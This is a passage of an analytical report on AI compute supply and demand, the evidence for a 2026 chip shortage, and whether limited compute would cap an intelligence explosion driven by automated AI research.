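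The argument is more convincing for chip factories. They take longer to build than data centres, and TSMC would bear the cost if demand fell before they opened. Epoch AI accepts that a tenfold increase might add as little as four months, but expects lead times to slow growth somewhat.

### Limits to chip energy efficiency

More efficient chips allow more computing from the same power supply, but physics limits how efficient they can become. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 8-bit operation, more than 100 million times as much.

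Real chips can't get close to Landauer's figure. A single operation switches many transistors, each of which needs far more than the minimum energy to work reliably, and chips also lose energy in their wiring and through leaking current. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added up these losses for CMOS chips, the type in use today, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. Their central estimate of the maximum is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. Epoch AI cites the same paper for a more cautious estimate, that efficiency can improve at least 50-fold.

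If efficiency improves by 28% a year, a 50-fold gain takes about 16 years and a 200-fold gain about 21. Even at the 43% a year estimated from recent data centres, a 50-fold gain takes 11 years. Engineering problems could slow progress much sooner, but these physical limits are unlikely to determine how much compute exists in 2030.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. It thought this could continue in the short term, though cost would eventually limit it. The trend ended almost at once. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in OpenAI's data, used about 1,900 petaflop/s-days in 2017, and GPT-3 used about 3,600 in 2020. Compute had roughly doubled, while the trend implied more than 500-fold growth. OpenAI had wrongly assumed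 that a one-time change would continue. Researchers had gone from using a few chips to hundreds or thousands, and they could not repeat that increase without spending far more.

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) made the opposite mistake in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They found that better results in areas such as image recognition had required enormous increases in compute, and warned that progress along the same lines was becoming unaffordable. They later calculated in an article that halving the error rate in image recognition would take more than 500 times the compute. But training compute kept growing 4- to 5-fold a year, because developers were willing to spend far more than the warning implied. Methods improved too, as the researchers had said they would have to. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, a 500-fold increase in effective compute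 takes about two and a half years.

In *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology extended OpenAI's trend. They calculated that by 2026 the largest training run would cost as much as the US economy produces in a year. They rightly concluded that the trend was unaffordable and could not last, but they expected growth in compute to contribute much less to AI progress from then on. The growth rate they tested was already out of date. Training costs rose about 2.5-fold a year, and in 2025 the compute for a leading model still cost only hundreds of millions of dollars.

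A simpler forecast would have done better. According to Epoch AI, someone who extended the 2020 trend of about fourfold growth a year would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 reasonably well. But this is one successful prediction from a period when investors kept providing more money, so it is weak evidence of what happens when they stop.

It is too early to judge the 2024 study's forecast for 2030, but its assumptions about chips have held up well. It assumed that the number of chips would grow 30% to 100% a year and that chips would get 44% faster each year, which implies that annual sales of computing power would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. Actual growth since 2024 has been about 2.5 times a year. The study's ranking of the limits looks less certain, because it expected power to be the first limit, but the clearest shortages in 2026 are in packaging and advanced logic.

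## Estimating demand and recognising a shortage

A limited supply of chips holds AI back only if people want more computing than the chips can deliver. Nobody can count that demand directly, so forecasters build it up from three quantities:

demand for compute = number of tasks × tokens per task × operations per token

Suppose ten million people each give a model 20 tasks a day, and each task takes 5,000 tokens. Together they need a trillion tokens a day. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter it uses, one multiplication and one addition. A model that uses 32 billion parameters therefore needs 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, or 6.4 × 10²² FLOP a day in total. About 3,000 chips as fast as the H800 could do this at a utilisation of 0.25.

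Because the quantities multiply, demand can grow very quickly. If ten times as many people each use AI ten times as heavily, they need close to 100 times the compute, as Heim points out in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

### How better models create demand

A task is worth giving to a model if:

chance of success × value of the result > cost of tokens + cost of checking

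Suppose fixing a certain kind of software bug is worth $100, an attempt costs $5 in tokens, and an engineer spends $20 worth of time checking the result. If the model succeeds 20% of the time, an attempt is worth $20 on average and costs $25, so the company doesn't use the model for these bugs. If the next model succeeds 50% of the time, an attempt is worth $50, so the company uses the model on every bug of this kind. Cheaper tokens would have made much less difference, since even with free tokens the older model would only have broken even.

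Better models can also do longer tasks. Suppose a company uses a model for 1,000 one-hour jobs that take 100,000 tokens each, and a new model can also do 500 four-hour jobs that take 400,000 tokens each. The number of jobs rises by half, but token use triples, from 100 million to 300 million. Even if the new model needs only half as many tokens for the same work, the total is 150 million, still more than before.

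### How many tokens the chips could write

In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published in May 2026, Epoch AI calculated how many tokens a second the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi has a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. The calculation covers the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which come in racks of 72 and made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute.

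A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads all the input tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one. In the second, called decode, it writes the output one token at a time. For each new token, the rack has to move the model's parameters and each user's stored results from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Its memory bandwidth is the speed at which it can move this data. Epoch AI assumed that each stage takes as long as its arithmetic or its data movement, whichever is longer.

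Each of Kimi's parameters takes up half a byte, so the whole model takes up 500 gigabytes. A GB200 rack can move 576 terabytes a second:

500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s = 0.87 milliseconds per token

An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes at least 0.87 seconds, even if the rack has only one user. With one user, most of the rack's arithmetic circuits sit idle during that time. Operators avoid this waste by serving many users at once (batching), so that each time the rack moves the parameters, it produces one token for every user in the batch.

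If each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, each extra user adds about 0.5 milliseconds of data movement and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, mostly for reading the input. The rack can also read the next batch's input while it writes answers for the present one, which uses its spare arithmetic capacity. For a batch of B users, this gives:

time per batch in milliseconds = the larger of 869 + 0.5B and 1.5B

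| Users in the batch | Time per batch | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | 333 |

With fewer than 869 users, memory bandwidth limits how many tokens are produced, so faster arithmetic would not produce any more. Beyond that threshold, arithmetic speed is the limit, and adding users only makes each of them wait longer. Longer inputs lower the threshold because the work of relating every token to the earlier ones grows with the square of the input's length. With 25,000 tokens of input, the threshold is 130 users.

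Operators can also have a small model guess the next few tokens and the large model check them all at once. Speculative decoding, as this is called, reduces data movement, so it helps only where memory bandwidth is the limit. Epoch AI estimates that it raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 in those cases.

Real systems are slower than these formulas predict. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 measured runs from a SemiAnalysis collection. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. The predictions fitted best with chips running at 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, and with an extra 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lowered the estimate for a full GB200 rack from just over 600,000 output tokens a second to 400,000. At that speed, the 27,000 GB200 racks would produce about 11 billion tokens a second, and the GB300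 racks would bring the total to 20 billion.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second, all racks | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Between the shortest and longest requests, output falls 40-fold, but total tokens processed fall only about threefold. Most of the capacity for long requests goes into reading the input. An agent often sends nearly the same long text at each step, and an operator that stores the results of the first reading can avoid rereading it. Epoch AI treated every request as new, so the 500 million figure is probably too low for such agents.

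Other errors could make the estimates too high. The measured runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the 400,000 figure is an extrapolation. Leading models may also need more compute per token than Kimi. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi. Even allowing for a higher profit margin, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.5 is significantly larger.

### How many tokens people want

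Google says it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the estimated total for all providers is about 5 billion a second. These figures probably include input as well as output. Even if all 5 billion were output, the chips could produce them whether each request had 8,000 or 25,000 tokens of input. But the figures cover only requests that providers served, not those that users gave up on or never made because of limits and prices.

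Epoch AI therefore estimated how many tokens would be needed if many more people used AI as much as today's heaviest users do. It started with the 14 million software engineers who use AI daily, about 47% of a total of 30 million. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which is roughly a million output tokens per person per day, assuming 25 input tokens for each output token. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough to buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At these two rates, 14 million engineers would use roughly 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second.

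The upper figure is hard to believe as an estimate of present demand. Apple's $300 a day is a spending limit, not an average. If 14 million engineers each spent that much every day for 250 working days, the total would be over $1 trillion a year. At the same token prices, Meta's rate costs about $12 a day per person, or $42 billion a year for all 14 million. That is more plausible, but it leaves out everyone who isn't a software engineer.

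For requests with 25,000 tokens of input, one chip could serve about 150 people at Meta's rate if they spread their use evenly over the day, but only about 50 if they all worked in the same eight hours.

Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, the rate at which both Google's token count and the estimate for all providers have grown. Tokens rose 15-fold in a year at OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. These counts don't show how fast demand for compute grew, because users may have moved to smaller models or longer inputs.

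### When demand would overtake supply

The table applies the crossing-time formula from the start of the report to these estimates. In it, demand grows tenfold a year, and supply grows either 3.4-fold or 4.6-fold a year from its level at the end of 2025.

| Input per 1,000 output tokens | Demand starts at 200 million, supply grows 3.4-fold | Same, 4.6-fold | Demand starts at 4 billion, supply grows 3.4-fold | Same, 4.6-fold |
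|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4.3 years | 5.9 years | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 25,000 | 3.2 years | 4.4 years | 0.4 years | 0.5 years |
| 128,000 | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | Already overtaken | Already overtaken |

The two supply rates, 3.4-fold and 4.6-fold, measure different things. The first is the yearly growth in how much arithmetic the world's chips can do. Memory bandwidth is growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI expects the slower of the two to determine long-run growth for a model of fixed size. The second is the growth in agent capacity given earlier. Arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the same year, so the 4.6-fold rate isn't evidence that growth in chip supply had sped up from 3.4-fold.

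Using 4.6 instead of 3.4 makes every crossing time 39% longer. Uncertainty about demand and request length matters much more. For coding agents, the middle row is probably the most useful, and it gives crossing times from five months to more than four years.

Some of the errors in starting supply may roughly cancel out. The calculation leaves out about 60% of the world's AI compute, but it assumes every included chip serves users. If the missing chips worked equally well and half of all compute went to research, as at OpenAI in 2025, supply would be 1.25 times the figure in the table. That would delay the crossing by two or three months. But if leading models need three times as much compute per token as Kimi, the crossing comes about a year earlier at the lower supply rate.

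### Demand at a stated price

These crossing times assume that token prices stay the same. People want more of almost anything when it is cheaper, so a figure for demand means little without a price. Suppose providers can supply 100 units of computing, and customers want different amounts at different prices:

| Price per unit | Customers want | Customers get | Unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
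| $3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| $4 | 70 | 70 | 0, with 30 units idle |

At $2 there is a shortage, and providers have to ration. At $3 some customers drop out and the shortage disappears, even though no chips have been added. Compute is still a binding constraint at $3, since one more unit would let someone do useful work that they now can't afford.

How far the price must rise depends on how strongly customers react to it. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If demand at the present price is k times supply and ε stays constant, the price has to rise by a factor of:

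k^(1/ε)

If customers want twice what providers can supply, the price doubles when the elasticity ε is 1 and rises by about 41% when ε is 2. With demand growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply at a fixed price grows 2.9-fold each year. If ε is 1, the price of tokens from a model of fixed size would then almost triple every year.

Ordinary users might still pay less for the same work. A newer model that needs a fifth of the computation would do the job for 40% less even if the price of computation tripled. Epoch AI expects companies to pay high prices to use the largest models for work such as programming, while most other users move to smaller models that keep improving.

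### Signs of a shortage in 2026

Anthropic planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth in a year. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue and usage grew at a pace that would multiply them about 80-fold in a year, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in remarks that the French technology site Clubic reported in May. At that pace, demand grows about 3.0-fold in a quarter, compared with about 1.8-fold at the planned pace, so Anthropic ended the quarter with about 70% more demand than it had planned for. Its reported revenue is consistent with this, rising from an annualised $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion about a quarter later, according to taekim.

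Anthropic couldn't build new data centres within a quarter, so it rationed computing power. Besides tightening usage limits, it stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from using flat-rate subscriptions. The head of Claude Code, its programming product, said the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. Scientific American also reports that Anthropic began giving users its smaller Sonnet model by default, and that ChatGPT's automatic mode chooses which model answers each question.

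None of these changes proves a shortage, because a company with spare chips might also send easy questions to a cheaper model. The evidence is much stronger when several of them happen within weeks of a demand surge the company didn't plan for.

OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using Codex, its programming assistant, each week was growing to four million. If every chip-hour has a profitable use elsewhere, a product has to earn more than its own running costs to be worth keeping. Sora may not have earned enough, but OpenAI could also have closed it for lack of customers. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* that OpenAI wrote in a memo to investors that "compute is now a product constraint". The memo is weak evidence of a shortage, because OpenAI was using it to promote its lead over Anthropic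 in computing capacity.

The roughly 30% rise in hourly GPU prices during 2026 is harder to explain without a shortage, because older chips usually become cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. Memory prices rose much more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled an increase of roughly five- to sevenfold, according to GamesRadar+'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists everyone should “be able to buy a lot of RAM”*.

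A 30% price rise could balance the 2.9-fold gap implied by Epoch AI's growth rates only if ε were about 4, meaning that a 1% price rise reduced demand by about 4%. More likely, usage limits and more efficient models closed most of the gap, or demand for computing grew more slowly than the number of tokens. The evidence therefore supports a real shortage in 2026, particularly at Anthropic, but a smaller one than the token counts alone suggest.

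### Altman's warning about double counting

In November 2026, news reports said that Altman had warned chipmakers against counting the same demand twice. The public source is an interview on 16 November at the news outlet Semafor's conference in Menlo Park, California. *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) quotes his remarks from that event. Infobae's *Sam Altman elogió a Jensen Huang, pero evitó pronunciarse sobre su regreso* (2026) cites Fox News as the source of nearly the same remarks.

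Altman may have made the argument earlier in private. Amprazis (2026) writes in *Sam Altman* that Altman presented it on 31 October to about 50 heads of Samsung companies at a closed meeting in South Korea. Neither Duprey nor Infobae mentions that meeting.

The Chinese financial news service 格隆汇 published a longer version of his answer in *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026). Altman said that for years the industry had essentially one supplier of AI chips, so people planning production could ask companies like OpenAI how much they would need. Now there are many suppliers, and he thinks many of them are "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips". He added that demand was sound, but that OpenAI could not buy every supplier's whole output and did not need to.

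Suppose AI developers will buy 10 gigawatts' worth of chips next year, and three chipmakers each expect to sell them 6 gigawatts' worth. Together, the chipmakers reserve memory and packaging for 18 gigawatts. Adding up their plans would overestimate demand by 80%, even if each plan looks reasonable on its own. If memory makers build enough factories to supply all 18 gigawatts, the shortage could turn into a surplus.

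Altman was describing overlapping sales forecasts, not customers placing the same order twice. A binding order is much better evidence of demand than a forecast, but a chipmaker's binding order for memory may still be based on its own optimistic forecast. The memory maker Micron has commitments for more than 75% of its fiscal 2027 shipments, according to Duprey, and can't say when supply will catch up with demand. No one could tell from those commitments whether two of Micron's customers were expecting to sell to the same developer.

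Adding up demand by buyer avoids the double counting. OpenAI plans to have 30 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, and Nvidia says OpenAI has committed to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment by then. If both figures count power in the same way, all other suppliers together can sell OpenAI at most 18 gigawatts, minus whatever capacity it already has. The buyer's plans also need checking against the data centres it can open. US voters approved around 40 measures restricting or banning new data centres in the November elections, according to AFP's report in The Standard, *OpenAI's Altman acknowledges public anger over data centers*.

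Samsung replied that it saw no bubble and that independent cloud companies made up only 8% of the market, Amprazis reports. That figure is relevant to whether heavily indebted cloud companies could bring the market down, but not to Altman's point, which concerns the largest buyers. The 29% fall in Nvidia's share price in the month before the warning became news isn't relevant to his point either. Nvidia's chief executive had left the week before the conference, so the fall may have had little to do with demand for chips.

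The warning is consistent with a shortage, because chips can be scarce now while suppliers plan too much capacity for two years' time. In October, Altman had described a "very supply constrained environment", as quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*. He expects the need for computing to keep growing in the long run, with ups and downs. As a large buyer, OpenAI also benefits when its suppliers feel less sure of their sales, so he has a stake in his estimate of the overlap.

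### Whether useful work for compute runs out

Some economists argue that compute will stay scarce no matter how much of it exists. In 2024 the economics writer Noah Smith used this idea to explain why people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. Suppose an hour on a chip can produce either legal research worth $100 or bookkeeping worth $20. If chips are scarce, using one for bookkeeping means giving up the research, so a company will pay a person $15 to do the bookkeeping. If chips are so plentiful that all the research gets done anyway, using a chip for bookkeeping costs only $2 in electricity and wear, and the person loses the job.

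Smith's argument therefore holds only if valuable new uses for compute appear at least as fast as new chips. He expects them to, because there would also be more valuable work for more capable AI to do. The example shows what follows if compute stays scarce, but it can't establish that it will stay scarce.

The economist Pascual Restrepo reached a related conclusion in 2025 with a mathematical model of an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As compute grows, the economy automates every task that would otherwise hold back growth, and output eventually rises in proportion to compute. An additional chip would then always add to output, so its shadow price would never fall to zero. Wages would approach the value of the compute needed to do the same work, while workers' share of total income would shrink towards zero. The result depends on no other input, such as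 land or raw materials, limiting output.

Demand for particular kinds of work can also saturate. A company needs only one correct set of accounts, and the thousandth attempt at a research problem usually adds much less than the tenth. Demand for compute would keep growing only if new kinds of work replaced the saturated ones.

Efficiency gains could also help end a shortage. Suppose the number of tasks triples in a year and each takes twice as many tokens, but each token needs only a fifth of the computation. Demand for compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 2 ÷ 5 = 1.2. If supply grows 3.4-fold in the same year, even a serious shortage would soon become a surplus.

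Cheaper computing also encourages people to use more of it, so the elasticity matters here too. If better methods cut the computation per task to a fifth and the price falls in proportion, the number of tasks rises by a factor of 5^ε, and total demand for compute changes by a factor of:

5^(ε − 1)

Demand for compute more than doubles with an elasticity of 1.5, stays the same with an elasticity of 1, and falls by more than half with an elasticity of 0.5. Total spending on AI has risen while the cost of a fixed result has fallen, which is what an elasticity above 1 would produce. But models also improved and reached many new customers over the same period, and either change could have raised spending even with an elasticity below 1.

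Even if Smith and Restrepo are right that scarcity will last, AI developers may not face a permanent shortage. Wheat has never been free, yet a bakery can usually buy as much as it wants at the market price. Similarly, compute could always be worth something even if one more chip added no more value than it cost to make and run.

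## Testing whether AI research is limited by compute

AI developers use much of their compute for experiments on new methods. If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, a developer might suddenly have the equivalent of millions of researchers. Their discoveries would make the next AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run, which could speed up later discoveries. If progress accelerated this way on fixed hardware, it would be a software intelligence explosion. In a survey cited in Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion.

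The main objection is that all these researchers would have to share the same chips. They would also have to make up for the lost growth in compute. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research organisation Forethought, assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. On that assumption, if compute stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep AI progress at its present speed.

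### How fixed hardware could cap research

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with this formula:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

For AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how important compute is, and r sets how easily labour can replace compute. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If it is 0.5 and researchers become 10% cheaper relative to compute, a developer that minimises its costs uses only about 5% more researchers per chip.

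If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so output can never exceed:

a^(1/r) × K

Suppose that a is 0.5 and that K, L and therefore Y all start at 1. If r is −0.4, the cap is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. With compute fixed, even an unlimited number of researchers could make progress only about 5.7 times as fast, while doubling the compute would double the cap. Close to the cap, adding another researcher speeds up progress by almost nothing.

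| r | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 316 | None |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, estimates that an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human. If every researcher did that much work with the same chips, progress would be 3.5 times as fast with r at −0.4 and 7.1 times as fast with r at 0.

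### The dispute over how tight the cap is

Epoch AI raised the objection in this form in a 2025 article. It knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it used an estimate of 0.7 from US manufacturing, which corresponds to an r of about −0.4. It argued that, at this value, a software intelligence explosion would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold.

Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that he doubts economists' estimates of r apply to AI research. He had heard that these estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap progress at between about 2 and 100 times its present pace. One reason for his doubt is that they come from settings where the amount of labour per unit of capital varied only about twofold. This is a serious weakness because, in the formula, doubling labour raises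 output by 38% if r is −0.4 and by 41% if r is 0, a difference that is very hard to measure. With 100,000 times the labour, however, the two values give results that differ by a factor of 57.

Davidson also notes that estimates of r over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. He thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. But they would still have to find out which new ways of working succeed, and that might take experiments too.

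Another of his reasons is that economists measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company, instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times. This alone doesn't remove the cap, because in the formula a smarter researcher counts as several ordinary ones. It would help if smarter researchers could learn more from each experiment.

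Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on such models. Doubling both inputs doubles output whatever the value of r, so the cap would rise as software improved.

Critics answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs. A more efficient method doesn't change how many of these experiments developers can run, because they use it to train better models with the same compute. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of these experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms have kept improving.

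His reply is weaker if some methods save more compute in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Growth in the size of training runs could then have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until training compute catches up. It also suggests a less pessimistic explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' finding: developers whose compute kept growing had little reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, but they might start looking if that growth stopped.

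Davidson thinks it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones early. He therefore thinks r is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

That range for r depends on his choice of 0.5 for a. If a developer divides its budget well, a equals the share of research spending that goes on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests that a is roughly two thirds. With r at −0.2, the cap then falls from 32 to 7.6, below the tenfold speed-up that Davidson considers the lowest plausible maximum. Keeping the cap at 32 would require an r of about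 −0.12.

### Evidence from four laboratories' budgets

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and a company that can easily replace staff with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee. They fitted this relationship:

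ln(compute per employee) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If wages double relative to the price of compute and a company responds by using four times as much compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. An elasticity above 1 means r is positive, so there is no cap.

The second version counts frontier-size experiments instead of operations. If the largest training run takes 10²³ FLOP, 10²⁴ FLOP of research compute is enough for ten such experiments, but if the largest run takes 10²⁴, it is enough for only one. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments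 also rises.

The two versions give different results because they measure the price of compute differently. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. One version uses the price per operation, which fell relative to wages, so the growing share implies that companies were using compute to replace something else. The other uses the price of a frontier-size experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. In that case, the growing share implies that companies probably can't do without compute. The estimate therefore depends on whether researchers need many operations or a few very large experiments, and the data don't show which.

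Another problem with the data is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This would do no harm if the true ratio was different but constant, but Denain and Wu's later estimates, given at the start of this report, show that it varies between companies.

The assumption also builds part of the second result into the data. It keeps the number of frontier-size experiments the same for every company and year, and it puts training compute on both sides of the equation. So although the second version explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, this is weak evidence for it.

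There were only 27 observations, and staff numbers included people who do no research. For many of the years covered, wage data came from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The paper calls the results of its further checks "qualitatively similar", but one check, which calculated compute prices differently, reduced the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. An elasticity of 0.89 does imply a cap, but if a is 0.5, that cap is over 300 times the present pace.

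### Whether progress would sustain itself

Even if labour can easily replace compute, progress won't accelerate if new ideas become harder to find faster than researchers multiply. Whitfill and Wu write the growth of algorithmic efficiency, A, as:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is research effort, the output of the formula for combining compute and labour. θ is a constant, φ describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. When AI does the research and the elasticity is above 1, growth becomes explosive if φ + λ is greater than 1. When the elasticity is below 1 and the number of experiments is fixed, growth becomes explosive only if φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers could then have caused explosive growth without AI.

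Cunningham and colleagues express a similar condition in quantities that developers could measure. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. Progress accelerates on its own if the strengths of these three effects, multiplied together, exceed 1.

Efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year, so the effect of effort on algorithms is assumed to be 1, meaning that 1% more effort eventually leads to 1% more efficiency. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold. For the product of these two effects and the effect of capability on research effort to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5). One point is the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus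 4.8.

The estimate of the actual effect starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering work. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

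Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. METR (2026) surveyed a wider group of technical workers, and their median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. Those figures would give only 2% to 4% per point. Research effort also includes compute, so doubling researchers' productivity less than doubles total research effort.

A different estimate of efficiency growth could reverse the conclusion. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses for training as a whole, and research effort still tripled, the effect of effort on algorithms would be ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.1. The threshold would then fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. The calculation therefore gives some reason to think progress was not yet sustaining itself, but doesn't rule out that it was. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per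 point to rise as models improve.

Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose AI can improve only the parts of training that make up half of its cost. Even if those parts became free, efficiency would only double, and the remaining parts would limit further progress. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

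In practice, compute wouldn't stay fixed. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this adds to the feedback. Progress could therefore accelerate even if software alone couldn't sustain an acceleration, depending on how quickly companies could build new capacity.

### What laboratories' own figures show in 2026

Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI's records of research tasks it gave its models. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of the year, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than the average for that period. In Anthropic's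 records, AI worked on or led more than 90% of R&D tasks but completed none of them entirely alone.

At an 86% success rate, AI would complete a project of 20 such tasks without human help only 5% of the time. These figures are good evidence that AI could not yet replace AI researchers, but weaker evidence about the speed of research, because an assistant that needs frequent correction can still save a lot of time. Researchers may also have given the models harder tasks as the models improved, which would keep the success rate flat.

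METR's report on Anthropic provides more direct evidence of speed. It found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. According to Infobae, METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace possible, and staff used AI mainly as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

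Anthropic's recent estimates were lower. The technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos.

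METR's report is weak evidence on whether compute limits research. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view of the possible obstacles several times. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. Anthropic's supply of compute was also growing, so even a reliable finding would not show what would happen on fixed hardware.

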